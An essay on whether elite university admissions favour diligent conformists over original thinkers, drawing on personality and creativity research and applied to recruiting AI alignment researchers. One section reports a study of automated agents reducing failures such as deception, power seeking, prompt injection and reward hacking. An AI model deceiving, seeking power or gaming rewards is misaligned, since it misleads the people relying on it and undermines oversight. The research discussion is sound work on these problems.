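| Hong and Page | Ability varies, but everyone is competent | A varied team of competent people |

None of these models supports trading ability for originality. Four of them leave out differences in talent, and Hong and Page's includes only competent solvers, so they don't help a recruiter choose between an able conformist and a less able original. The earlier calculation, which counted people with both traits, is therefore closer to the practical problem.

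Epistemic landscape models are a poor fit for a field without a paradigm. Weisberg and Muldoon assumed that all scientists working on a topic agree about which results are significant, and they described everything their agents do as "normal science", Kuhn's term for work within a paradigm. Researchers in a preparadigmatic field disagree about which results are significant, so someone who produces a result that the others consider insignificant has not yet made a contribution they will recognise.

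### Is alignment still preparadigmatic?

Most of this argument concerns alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Dovetail works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an agent is and what it means for one to have goals. Its wiki page *Pre-paradigmatic* applies that label to agent foundations and to alignment more generally, though it says that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems. The researcher John Wentworth concludes that people in such a field must spend a lot of effort explaining their own frames because they lack shared ones. Franklin's example suggests that solving a problem other people already care about may persuade them faster than explanation would.

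Some recent writers think the disagreement goes deeper than methods. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment is not well defined, because it presupposes a stable set of human values that someone could identify. He adds that where researchers can define it, they can't solve it, and where it looks solvable, solving it might not prevent the harm, since much of the risk will come from many people and AI systems interacting. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also notes that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. Vague terms don't necessarily stop a science, though, since geneticists made great progress for decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of.

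Researchers disagree even about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers the simple definition that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It argues that many researchers would accept this definition but often speak and act as if some work on such harms did not count. If so, the field could overlook original people who work on subjects that its researchers don't count as AI safety.

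Others think that some of alignment is no longer preparadigmatic, especially work that uses machine learning methods. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, an earlier proposal, observed that preparadigmatic research is hard to divide among many researchers, and recommended building on what had already worked in machine learning. Much of the field now works that way. Researchers have public benchmarks for deception, flattery of users and resistance to malicious requests, so they can agree on whether a method has improved a score. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its graphs are based on the writer's intuitions.

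According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a number of researchers now think the field is most of the way to solving alignment. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. This optimism makes the need for radically new ideas seem less urgent to those who share it, but it doesn't show that the field has a paradigm, since researchers can agree that models behave better without agreeing why.

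*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, settling on a framework too early. It builds on Kuhn's view that scientists choose between frameworks by weighing shared but imprecise values, such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and for alignment it adds the safety margin under worst-case uncertainty. It also proposes rules on transparency, replication and adversarial testing, arguing that without them, high stakes and incompatible frameworks tend to reward premature consensus. This is the problem Zollman described, and a field that has just acquired some benchmarks has an incentive to settle on whatever improves its scores.

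Some people in the field prefer to compare AI safety with complex engineering, such as the Apollo programme, rather than use Kuhn's vocabulary. They point out that Kuhn wrote mainly about sciences whose aim is discovery, where rival schools may disagree even about what would count as progress. On this view, AI safety researchers know that they want to build an advanced AI system that is good for people, and are unsure only how to do it. The same people expect theories of AI systems to look more like biology than physics, with a lot of detailed work left to do once the general picture is clear. If they are right, the field needs many capable people who can work to a plan, and elite universities have plenty of them.

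The comparison has two weak points. Apollo's engineers could tell whether a rocket had reached orbit, whereas Großmann denies that anyone has specified the goal of alignment well enough to check whether it has been met. Engineering also doesn't obviously favour conventional people. In "The Essential Tension", Kuhn suggested that applied scientists, whose problems come from outside their discipline, may benefit from a broader and less rigid education than pure scientists get.

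Much of this dispute seems to come from treating alignment as one kind of research. Researchers who reduce measured deception in a language model share problems, methods and standards of success, which is most of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm. Much less is shared among those who ask what a goal is, or how to supervise a system more capable than themselves. The argument for unconventional recruits is stronger for this second group, and a recruiter who fills both kinds of post from one list of candidates may choose badly for one of them.

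### What automated research may change

AI agents may soon take over some of the work that already has clear standards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in August 2026, tested how well agents can do it. They chose ten failures for which benchmarks exist:

- sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief)
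- jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour and received a score on three to five benchmarks. The score was the fraction of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions. The researchers barred them from copying behaviour from a stronger model and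 rejected any method that clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the best method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, Chen, Wen and Kirchner recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents reported the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates the agents' result. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it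 as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better.

The study's agents were very conventional. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals were variants of one published technique. An AI judge, which is a crude test of originality, gave the agents' winning methods novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that the judge considered novel, the scores rose to 64 and 66. In open-ended audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference across 30 runs with one and 30 without. With such clear targets, neither novelty nor human direction brought a reliable advantage.

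Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. They suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. An earlier Anthropic study reached a similar view, that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no benchmark, but they propose automating part of that work too, with a model that predicts new failures and a system that turns a few examples into a test. They do not argue that original people will become more valuable because somebody has to notice a new kind of failure before anyone can measure it.

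Their revised title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, makes a narrower claim than the original. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about alignment work outside that scope. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then release a dangerous system believing they had made it safe. If that is right, agents can't yet replace people on the least settled parts of alignment, where the case for unconventional researchers is strongest.

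## What tests and surveys of applicants and students show

Whether elite universities are short of unconventional people depends on how originality correlates with the admissions score, a correlation the earlier model had to assume. Psychologists have measured parts of it by comparing grades, test scores, interviews and activities with personality traits and tests of creativity. They mostly studied ordinary school pupils or applicants to less famous colleges, which is partly an advantage because range restriction would hide most of any pattern among Harvard students.

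### Grades, tests and diligence

Most of this research uses the Big Five, the broad personality traits that psychologists measure most often: conscientiousness, openness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. *Personality Predictors of Academic Outcomes* (Noftle and Robins, 2007) compared these traits with students' grades and SAT scores. Conscientiousness best predicted grades at both school and college, while openness best predicted SAT verbal scores. Both results held across four samples and four questionnaires.

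Conscientious students also earned higher college grades than others with the same school grades and SAT scores, partly because they put in more effort. Students evidently still differ a good deal in diligence after admission. Fred Oswald, who co-wrote a review of 51 studies on personality and college grades, said in a Rice University news story that admissions generally does not select "directly or heavily" on personality (Ruth, 2013). It can still do so indirectly, through grades.

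*Beyond Competencies* (Roemer, Lechner and Rammstedt, 2022) cites a meta-analysis that put the correlation of academic achievement with conscientiousness at 0.27 and with openness at 0.16. If universities admitted the top 1 percent on achievement alone, and these correlations held all the way up the scale, their students would average 0.72 standard deviations above the population in conscientiousness and 0.43 above it in openness. Deresiewicz and Brooks are right that such a filter favours diligence, but it also favours curiosity, though less strongly.

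The other three traits had correlations with achievement between -0.09 and 0.09. One of them is agreeableness, the tendency to trust and cooperate with others, which is probably the closest of the five to a wish to please. In Deresiewicz's terms, high achievers seem more likely to be hoop-jumpers than teacher-pleasers. But agreeableness is only a rough proxy for conformity, since a disagreeable person can still want what everyone else wants.

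Grades and tests favour different people. Westphal, Vock and Kretschmann (2021), in *Unraveling the Relationship Between Teacher-Assigned Grades, Student Personality, and Standardized Test Scores*, used data on 14,710 German ninth-graders in 922 classes. The students reported their grades, filled in a short personality questionnaire and took standardised tests in mathematics and reading.

| Correlation with | Conscientiousness | Openness | Agreeableness |
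|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics grade | 0.19 | within ±0.12 | within ±0.12 |
| German grade | 0.21 | 0.18 | within ±0.12 |
| Mathematics test | −0.13 | within ±0.04 | −0.16 |
| Reading test | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.13 |

If a university took the top 1 percent by mathematics grades, its students would average about 0.5 standard deviations above the population in conscientiousness. If it used the mathematics test instead, they would average about 0.35 below, and if it counted both equally, about 0.1 above. So the weight an admissions office gives to each measure could decide whether its students are more or less conscientious than average.

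Teachers seem to reward diligence for its own sake. In a survey that Westphal and colleagues cite, more than 1,400 secondary-school teachers said they considered work habits, effort and participation when setting grades. Among the German pupils, test scores explained 8 to 11 percent of the variation in grades, and personality explained another 8 to 10 percent. Roemer and colleagues studied 7,861 German pupils in the seventh and ninth grades and found that most of the link between personality and grades remained after allowing for reasoning ability and knowledge of each subject.

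Openness worked differently, since open pupils got better grades partly because they knew more. Roemer and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which, among pupils with equal knowledge, the more open ones got better grades in German and worse ones in mathematics. The lower grades, in mathematics only, are the closest thing in these data to a school penalising curiosity.

The evidence for a negative link between diligence and test scores is thin. Westphal and colleagues measured conscientiousness with two statements, one about doing a thorough job and one about tending to be lazy. Pupils with higher mathematics scores were slightly more likely to call themselves lazy (a correlation of 0.13), but no less likely to call themselves thorough. Perhaps clever pupils can get by with less work, or mind less admitting that they are lazy. The broader contrast is better supported, because *What Grades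 and Achievement Tests Measure* (2016) found in several other data sets that personality matters relatively more for grades and intelligence relatively more for tests.

If the same holds in the United States, the elite colleges that dropped their test requirement probably admitted somewhat more conscientious classes in those years, and Pinker's plan to admit mainly by test score would produce less conscientious ones. Neither change would necessarily affect originality much, and to find out, researchers have to measure something closer to originality than conscientiousness.

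### One college's applicants

In *Do Traditional Admissions Criteria Reflect Applicant Creativity?*, Pretz and Kaufman (2017) asked 610 college applicants to complete several creativity tasks and compared the results with their SAT scores, class rank and interview ratings. All were applying to one small liberal arts college in the Mid-Atlantic region, according to UConn Today's *Creativity Found Lacking in College Admissions Process*.

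The tasks included a test of divergent thinking, which means producing many varied answers to an open question. Psychologists often use such tests to measure creativity, but disagree about how well the tests predict creative work. The applicants also wrote a caption for an ambiguous photograph and an essay about a dream project in their field, and described how they would spend a $1 million donation to their college. They also rated their own creativity in everyday life, scholarship, science, performance and art.

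The admissions criteria were only weakly related to these measures. Scientific American's *Does College Admissions Criteria Capture Creativity?* gives the fullest breakdown:

| Criterion | Went with higher scores on | Confidence in having ideas |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Essay, caption, self-rated scholarly and scientific creativity | No link |
| Class rank | Essay and self-rated scholarly creativity, both weakly | Lower in better-ranked students |
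| Interview | On-the-spot creative thinking, self-rated scholarly, scientific and performance creativity | No link |

None of the three was related to self-rated creativity in art or everyday life. The SAT was the best predictor of self-rated creativity in academic fields, and the strongest single link was between the mathematics section and creativity in science. Recruiters of researchers presumably care more about creativity in science than in art or everyday life, so these results slightly favor using tests.

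The result that attracted the most attention was about creative self-confidence, which the questionnaire measured with statements such as "I have a lot of good ideas". Students with a higher class rank agreed less with these statements. The Scientific American article concluded that admissions may be "actively penalizing our most creative students". Pretz and Kaufman wrote more cautiously that students who report the most confidence can look like weaker applicants.

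Their wording fits the evidence better, because the same high-ranked students wrote slightly more creative essays. The students may be modest, or they may be comparing themselves with other very able people. In other samples, people who believe in their own creativity also tend to be open, outgoing and, to a small degree, conscientious, so diligence probably isn't what makes people doubt their imagination. Still, students who don't expect to have good ideas may never try to start a line of research, even if their ideas would have been good, and that could matter to a young field.

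James Kaufman, the study's second author, conceded that its reliance on self-ratings was a limitation. The college was also small and unlike Yale, and anyone can write a good caption without ever having an important idea. But the study covered applicants rather than students the college had already chosen, which reduces the problem of range restriction. (It doesn't remove it, since many of the strongest and weakest pupils in the country would not have applied there.)

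Interviews did better than a sceptic might expect, but Kaufman doubted that the softer parts of an application can correct much. He told UConn Today that letters and personal statements count for far less than grades and test scores, and don't help students whose grades and scores are too low. He also said that interviewers generally learn less from interviews than they think. The Yale committee that Deresiewicz watched followed much the same order, considering grades and scores first.

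### What activities reveal

Deresiewicz complains most vividly about extracurricular activities. If teenagers collect them only to impress admissions officers, a long list should show ambition and stamina but nothing about creativity. Cotter, Pretz and Kaufman tested something close to this in *Applicant extracurricular involvement predicts creativity better than traditional admissions factors*, using 232 applicants to an undergraduate programme. They took SAT scores, class rank and activities from the admissions files and measured creativity with a divergent-thinking task, a self-assessment, a photo caption and an essay.

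Applicants who had belonged to art clubs wrote more creative captions, and this involvement explained twice as much of the variation in captions as SAT scores and class rank alone. Membership also predicted how creative applicants considered themselves in writing, acting and music, but SAT scores and class rank did not. Some activities therefore reveal creativity that grades and test scores miss, so admissions officers who read applicants' lists of activities may be doing more than counting credentials.

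Academic clubs showed the opposite pattern, with applicants who took part more intensely giving less creative answers on the divergent-thinking task. Cotter and colleagues call this curious and do not explain it. Such clubs may attract people who enjoy problems with one right answer, or people who want to strengthen an application, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. With 232 applicants, several kinds of club and four measures of creativity, either result could also be partly due to chance.

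It is hard to know how far this applies to the most selective universities. Someone who joins an art club without much thought of college probably likes art, but an applicant to Yale has much more reason to join for show, so membership should be weaker evidence of interest. The arts result also concerns captions and performance, so someone choosing mathematicians would want to see a similar link with original mathematics before giving it any weight.

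### Creativity and achievement in larger samples

School success and creativity are positively correlated, contrary to the long-standing idea that they pull in opposite directions. *Creativity and academic achievement* (Gajda, Karwowski and Beghetto, 2017) combined 782 results from 120 studies going back to the 1960s, with 52,578 participants in total. The average correlation was +0.22 (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.24), and it had not changed over time. It was stronger in studies that used creativity tests.

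In the earlier model, a correlation of about this size roughly tripled the share of highly original people. The elite pool would therefore have a high share of original people if creativity tests captured originality and universities selected only on achievement. Neither condition holds exactly, but the critics' argument depends on a negative correlation, and the best estimate for the closest available proxies is clearly positive.

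In *Educational Consequences of Creativity*, Beghetto and Karwowski (2018) report stronger links when researchers measure creativity with tasks from a particular subject: 0.38 for mathematics and 0.31 for language. This makes sense because someone who knows no mathematics will have few original ideas about it. It fits Kuhn's view that new work grows out of a thorough knowledge of old work. Beghetto and Karwowski also note that the link is stronger at some levels of achievement than at others, so an average across ordinary pupils is an unreliable guide to the top 1 percent.

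Creativity tests also differ greatly from creative work. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, looked at people's creative achievements instead. Across 117 correlations from 30 studies, people with higher intelligence scores had achieved slightly more, with an average correlation of 0.16. In the earlier model, selecting the top 1 percent with that correlation would raise the share of highly original people from 2.3 to about 5.6 percent. This figure is for intelligence, so it is better evidence of what the SAT might select for than of what a whole application might.

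Personality research supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Oleynick (2017) reports that openness is linked to creative thinking, hobbies, professions and achievement more consistently than any other Big Five trait is. School achievement has a small positive correlation with openness, so selecting students for school achievement should raise openness slightly rather than lower it.

None of these studies can show how much admissions officers affect the share of creative people admitted when they read essays and letters. Grades and tests might tilt the pool towards creative people, while readers who prefer a safe, polished essay tilt it back. For the overall correlation to be negative, those readers would have to outweigh grades and tests, which Kaufman says count for most.

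### Students at different colleges

*College Student Samples Are Not Always Equivalent*, by Katherine Corker of Kenyon College and colleagues, compared nearly 8,600 students at 30 American colleges and universities. Average personality differed significantly between colleges on each of the Big Five traits, even after the researchers adjusted for students' demographic backgrounds. But the differences were small, and if admission sorted people sharply by personality, they should be large. The college a student attended accounted for about 1 to 3 percent of the variation in personality, according to Jarrett (2017), *Personality differences uncovered between students at different US universities*.

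If differences between colleges account for 1 to 3 percent of the variance in personality, college averages have a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 1 for individual students. Even at a college two standard deviations above the average college in openness, for example, the average student would be only 0.20 to 0.35 student standard deviations above the average student overall. A recruiter could therefore find both very curious and very incurious people at any college.

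That doesn't quite refute the critics, because this range easily includes the gap of 0.27 that halved the share of highly original people in the earlier model.

Corker and colleagues also tested whether features of the colleges might explain the differences, but many of these tests found nothing significant. Jarrett lists links between students' personalities and a college's size, location, cost and admissions requirements, but none with how hard it is to get into. Students at more urban and diverse universities were more open, students at larger ones were more extraverted, and students at more expensive ones scored higher on neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability.

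Universities that required letters of recommendation had more agreeable students. Of all the links, this one is closest to the charge that admissions picks people who are good at pleasing adults. A teacher is more likely to write warmly about a pleasant pupil, and most elite universities ask for letters. But universities that ask for them differ from others in many ways, and Jarrett points out that such differences between student bodies could arise because certain students apply, because selectors prefer them, or because the university changes them.

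*Who feels like they belong?* also found a difference by college size, in another sample. Students entering large research universities were less open than students entering small liberal arts colleges, but the two groups did not differ significantly in conscientiousness. This slightly supports Deresiewicz's list of small colleges. However, the gap in openness was no longer significant at the end of the first year. It may also have nothing to do with selectivity, because the comparison was between types of college and some liberal arts colleges are extremely hard to get into.

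### Diligence and openness among scientists

Undergraduates have had little time to do original work, so a trade-off between diligence and originality might be easier to see among working scientists. In *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity*, Feist (1998) compared scientists with non-scientists, more creative scientists with less creative ones, and artists with non-artists.

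In 26 studies comparing scientists with other people, the largest differences were in conscientiousness. Scientists were moderately more careful, cautious and self-controlled. More creative scientists were 0.31 standard deviations more open than less creative ones, 0.39 more extraverted, and half a standard deviation higher on a measure of independence, according to Matuschak's notes on the meta-analysis, *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*. He does not list lower conscientiousness among the differences.

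Diligence therefore seems to help people become scientists, while openness and independence distinguish more creative scientists from their colleagues. If so, a filter that favours diligence does little harm unless it also selects against openness, and the school data suggest it doesn't.

When Feist combined all three comparisons, however, creative people were less conscientious and more open, hostile and impulsive. That combined result includes artists, who may account for much of the popular picture of the undisciplined genius. The comparisons among scientists are more relevant to a recruiter looking for scientists.

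Even those comparisons can't settle whether diligence and originality conflict. Working scientists have already been through years of exams and supervised research, and original people who lacked diligence may have dropped out before psychologists could test them. The career could also make people diligent, since carelessness tends to have bad consequences in a laboratory. And creativity is usually judged by reputation among colleagues, which favours people whose ideas the field already accepts and may miss the original people a preparadigmatic field might need.

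### Caution and the first job

Deresiewicz and Brooks also describe elite students as afraid of risk. A direct test would offer students at different colleges the same choices between a safe sum of money and a gamble. Critics usually cite students' first jobs instead. Deresiewicz's figure for finance and consulting is from 2010, but the Harvard student newspaper's survey of graduating seniors is much more recent.

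*The Graduating Class of 2026* (Avila Edwards, Hsu and Mete, 2026) reports that 62 percent of respondents were going straight to work. Nearly a fifth of these had chosen finance, 17 percent consulting and 15 percent technology. About half of those starting work, or roughly a third of all respondents, therefore went into these three industries. Another 12 percent of the class planned to attend graduate school, and 10 percent planned a fellowship.

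More than half of those entering finance and consulting named salary or prestige as their main reason, compared with 13 percent of everyone else. Seniors whose families earned more than $500,000 a year were more likely to go into finance than those in any lower income group, while those from families earning less than $40,000 most often chose technology. The richest graduates, at least, were probably drawn by status, habit or a taste for high pay rather than by financial need.

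Many seniors did not plan to stay in the industry they were entering. They most often hoped to be working in healthcare ten years later, and more than 15 percent hoped to be in academia. The Harvard Crimson (2023) asked an earlier class the same question and found that only 5 percent of those heading into consulting, and 37 percent of those heading into finance, wanted to be in the same industry a decade later. Taking a well-paid first job to keep one's options open is cautious, but a sensible person with unusual long-term plans might also do it.

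In *The Graduating Class of 2026* (Robinson, Kettles and colleagues, 2026), 680 of the 1,714 people who received the survey answered it. They resembled the class in gender and race, but nobody can check whether they also resembled it in ambition or caution. More seriously, the survey has no comparison group. Consulting firms don't recruit nearly as hard at most universities, so graduates elsewhere may choose differently because they get different offers rather than because they have more courage.

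Interviews can show how students came to want these jobs. For *Career Funneling* (2016), the sociologists Binder, Davis and Bloom interviewed 56 students and recent graduates of Harvard and Stanford in 2013 and 2014. Only two, both children of Wall Street workers, had arrived at college with even a basic knowledge of finance, and none had known anything about consulting. By the end of college, everyone knew about both, and most of those who chose other careers had at least considered finance, consulting or technology.

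Binder and colleagues describe how this happened. Students arrived ambitious but with little idea of what jobs existed. Each autumn, banks and consulting firms held receptions and information sessions on campus. At Stanford, the big three consulting firms wanted applications within about two weeks of the start of term. Companies paid for access to students. One Harvard senior said the careers office had sections for consulting and finance, a general one for non-profits, and then "other".

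Competition for jobs in finance and consulting was itself a large part of their appeal. A Harvard student who had never seen himself in finance became curious when his smartest friends began to apply. A Harvard graduate who had meant to go into public service described a stampede and joined it for fear of missing out. Students at Harvard and Stanford also saw an offer as proof of how they ranked among their classmates. Others talked about security, including one at Stanford who said his classmates arrived wanting to change the world and left wanting to work for McKinsey.

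Students then judged other jobs against these. One Stanford graduate cared deeply about education but decided against training as a teacher because she felt that "You can't just be a teacher after graduating from Stanford." A Harvard student said he was sceptical of any firm that recruited at a state school.

These interviews are better evidence of conformity than the personality studies, but weaker evidence about admissions. Harvard can't have chosen these students for wanting to be consultants, since they had never heard of consulting when they applied. It may have chosen people who will compete for whatever prize is offered, and Binder and colleagues mention the students' long record of success in structured contests. But the same students might have competed for other jobs if other famous employers had recruited them first and set a deadline.

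The jobs that elite students compete for have changed before. Binder and colleagues note that the State Department and the CIA drew elite graduates in the 1950s and 1960s, and medicine, law and corporate business did in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2007, 47 percent of Harvard seniors took jobs in finance and consulting. That share halved after the financial crisis, which must partly reflect a shortage of jobs, but it had recovered to 31 percent by 2014.

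The interviews probably exaggerate how common this path is. Binder and colleagues first recruited through business, finance, consulting and law clubs and only later widened the search, so 55 percent of their sample was considering finance or consulting. They also interviewed nobody at a less selective university, where students may be just as eager to follow their friends, but into different jobs. Recruiting through consulting clubs was least likely to reach students who ignored recruiting season, and those are the students a young research field might most want to meet.

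## What happens when the college, the incentives or the admissions test changes

The interviews at Harvard and Stanford can't show what the same students would have wanted at another college. Surveys have a similar limit. Even if one clearly found that elite students are unusually cautious, it wouldn't show whether admissions selected cautious students, college made them cautious, or they were responding to incentives.

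Researchers can separate these explanations when one thing changes and the rest stay roughly the same. If near-identical applicants go to different colleges, selection can't explain how they later differ. If established scientists take more risks once they have a more patient funder, the old funder's terms probably contributed to their earlier caution. If a university changes its admissions test, it can check whether it now admits different people. Each design has gaps, though. For example, comparing colleges doesn't separate shaping from incentives, because a college can change a student's habits and prospects at the same time.

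### Students on either side of a cut-off

The University of Delhi offers an unusually clean comparison. Most courses at its 79 colleges admit students on their average in the school-leaving exams. After students apply, each college announces the lowest average it will accept in each subject. Because examiners don't know whose papers they are marking and applicants don't know the cut-off in advance, it is practically impossible to arrange a score just above it.

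If a college sets its cut-off at 93 percent, an applicant with 93.1 gets in and one with 92.9 does not, though a gap that small is mostly luck. Applicants just above and just below the line should be about equally diligent, curious and brave. If they differ two years later, the likely cause is the college they attended. Economists call this design regression discontinuity, because they fit one curve to the students below the line and another to those above it, then look for a jump between the two.

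Some students who clear the line still go elsewhere, which makes the jump smaller than the college's real effect. The correction is a division:

$$\text{effect of the college} = \frac{\text{jump in the outcome at the cut-off}}{\text{jump in enrolment at the cut-off}}$$

In Delhi, scoring above the admission cutoff made students 68 percentage points more likely to enrol in the more selective colleges. If willingness to take risks jumped by 0.34 standard deviations at the cutoff, the effect on students who enrolled because they cleared it would be 0.34 / 0.68, or 0.5 standard deviations.

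Dasgupta, Mani and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Effects of Peers and Rank on Cognition, Preferences, and Personality*, with second- and third-year students of economics and commerce at 15 of the colleges. They surveyed about 2,000 students in early 2014 and kept the 1,331 who had got in on exam scores alone and had given enough information. They sorted the colleges into four tiers and compared students within five percentage points of a tier's cut-off. All the colleges teach the same syllabus, set the same exams and pay teachers the same, so the main difference at the cut-off is who a student's classmates are. Students just above the cut-off had classmates who averaged 2.5 points more in the school exams, and ranked lower in their class, than those just below.

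To measure willingness to take risks, the researchers gave each student 150 rupees, a little over $2, and let them bet any part of it on the roll of a die. Students who won got back three times their stake, and the rest lost it. The researchers also asked students to predict how many sums they would get right, and measured overconfidence as the ratio of the predicted number to the actual one. Students also answered a ten-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits.

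The table gives the estimated effects of attending a more selective college, in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | +0.66 (0.19) | −0.26 (0.26) |
| Overconfidence | −0.53 (0.30) | −0.14 (0.22) |
| Conscientiousness | +0.08 (0.26) | −0.56 (0.22) |
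| Extraversion | −0.29 (0.25) | −0.49 (0.19) |
| Openness | −0.03 (0.36) | −0.05 (0.12) |
| Agreeableness | +0.06 (0.24) | −0.02 (0.19) |

The clearest result is the opposite of what Deresiewicz would predict. Women who narrowly got into a more selective college staked roughly 11 to 13 percentage points more of their money than women who narrowly missed, about twice the usual gap between men and women in the sample. *Cognitive, Socioemotional and Behavioral Returns to College Quality* (Dasgupta, Mani and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reported that the increase was larger among women from poorer families. The fall in women's overconfidence is less certain, but it doesn't look like timidity either, since students on average predicted 64 percent more correct answers than they got.

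Men became less conscientious and less outgoing, and were more likely to say they attended fewer classes than their classmates. Dasgupta and colleagues think that men who moved from near the top of one group to the bottom of another lost confidence as students. Whatever the reason, these colleges were not making men more dutiful. The effects were also much the same among second-year and third-year students. If a college gradually taught caution, the effects should have been larger among students who had been there longer.

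One result favours the critics. When Dasgupta and colleagues looked only at the most selective tier, men just above the line scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on openness than men just below it. In the earlier model, a drop of 0.27 was enough to halve the share of highly original people, although openness is only a proxy for originality. The estimate rests on 304 observations, and the researchers advise caution about it. They also had no personality measures from before college, so they could check that the two groups had similar family backgrounds but not that they had similar personalities to begin with.

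It is hard to say how far this applies to the Ivy League. The design measures the effect on students who barely got in, and most of the students a recruiter meets at Harvard are not at the bottom of their class. Delhi's colleges don't consider essays or club presidencies in admissions. Many of their students live with their parents, so college probably takes up less of their lives than it does at Yale. And someone willing to bet a dollar on a die roll may still be afraid to turn down a job at McKinsey. The study does show that two or three years among higher achievers don't necessarily make people more cautious, as Deresiewicz and Brooks seem to assume they do.

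### Does university change personality at all?

Delhi's students would all have gone to college somewhere, so comparing them across the cut-offs can't show the effect of college itself. Schurer, Kassenboehmer and Leung (2015) studied that effect in *Do Universities Shape Their Students' Personality?*, using a national survey in Australia. They compared the 2005 and 2013 personality scores of 560 people who were between 15 and 19 in 2005 and had not yet entered university. By 2013, 185 of them had gone to university.

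The path to a degree clearly selected for conscientiousness. Among teenagers with similar cognitive test scores, those who were one standard deviation more conscientious were 5 percentage points more likely to have a degree by 2013 (the average chance was 23 percent). This implies that future graduates were already about 0.3 standard deviations more conscientious than equally able people who never graduated. Openness made no detectable difference to who got a degree.

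University did not seem to make people more diligent or less curious. Most of the sample became more conscientious as they grew up, but those who went to university changed by 0.09 standard deviations less than the rest. Their openness changed by 0.01 standard deviations more. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.09, so university could still have a small effect on either trait, but it is very unlikely to reduce openness by more than about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

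University did affect how sociable people were. Those who didn't go became less extraverted over the eight years, while those who went mostly did not, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. Men from poorer families also became considerably more agreeable at university, while men from the most privileged families became less agreeable. Schurer and colleagues suggest that the poorer students adopted the manners of the people around them. That may be a kind of conformity, but students new to the social class they had joined are not the people Deresiewicz had in mind.

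This comparison is weaker than the one in Delhi because people chose whether to go to university. Schurer and colleagues matched 105 university students with near-identical people who had not gone, and found no statistically significant differences in personality change, even in extraversion. The survey also groups all Australian universities together, so it could miss an effect at a few very selective ones. Still, the evidence favours selection over shaping, at least for diligence.

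### Randomly assigned classmates

Classmates are the part of college life most likely to spread conformity, and researchers can assign them at random. Shan and Zölitz (2023) ran an experiment for *Peers Affect Personality Development* in a compulsory first-year economics course at a Swiss university, with a new intake each autumn from 2018 to 2022. Students who signed up for a study group joined three others chosen at random from similar degree programmes. The groups worked on problem sets, discussed lectures and met socially, with a $20 voucher for the university bar. The analysis covers 963 students who answered questionnaires before the groups formed and again just before the final exam.

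Students became more like their groups in openness, conscientiousness and competitiveness, but not in extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. If the other members averaged one point higher in openness on a seven-point scale, a student's own openness rose by 0.12 points over the term. The rise was 0.09 points for conscientiousness and 0.11 for competitiveness, which was measured on a ten-point scale. Students therefore moved about a tenth of the way towards their groups in these three traits.

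Shan and Zölitz noticed that the three traits that spread were also the ones that predicted good marks. They suggest that students copy their peers' traits when doing so helps them academically. If that is right, the students were conforming selectively, and a university that rewarded other traits might see those spread instead. Openness was one of the traits that spread, and one of the three statements used to measure it was about being original and coming up with new ideas. Having imaginative peers made students somewhat more likely to describe themselves that way.

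These effects are too small to turn an elite university's students into conformists. If a university selected only on school achievement, the last section's figures imply that three typical classmates would raise a student's conscientiousness by about 0.06 standard deviations and openness by about 0.05 in a term. Random error in the questionnaires probably shrinks these estimates, and correcting for it roughly doubles them. Four years among hundreds of such people might have a much larger effect, but nobody has measured that.

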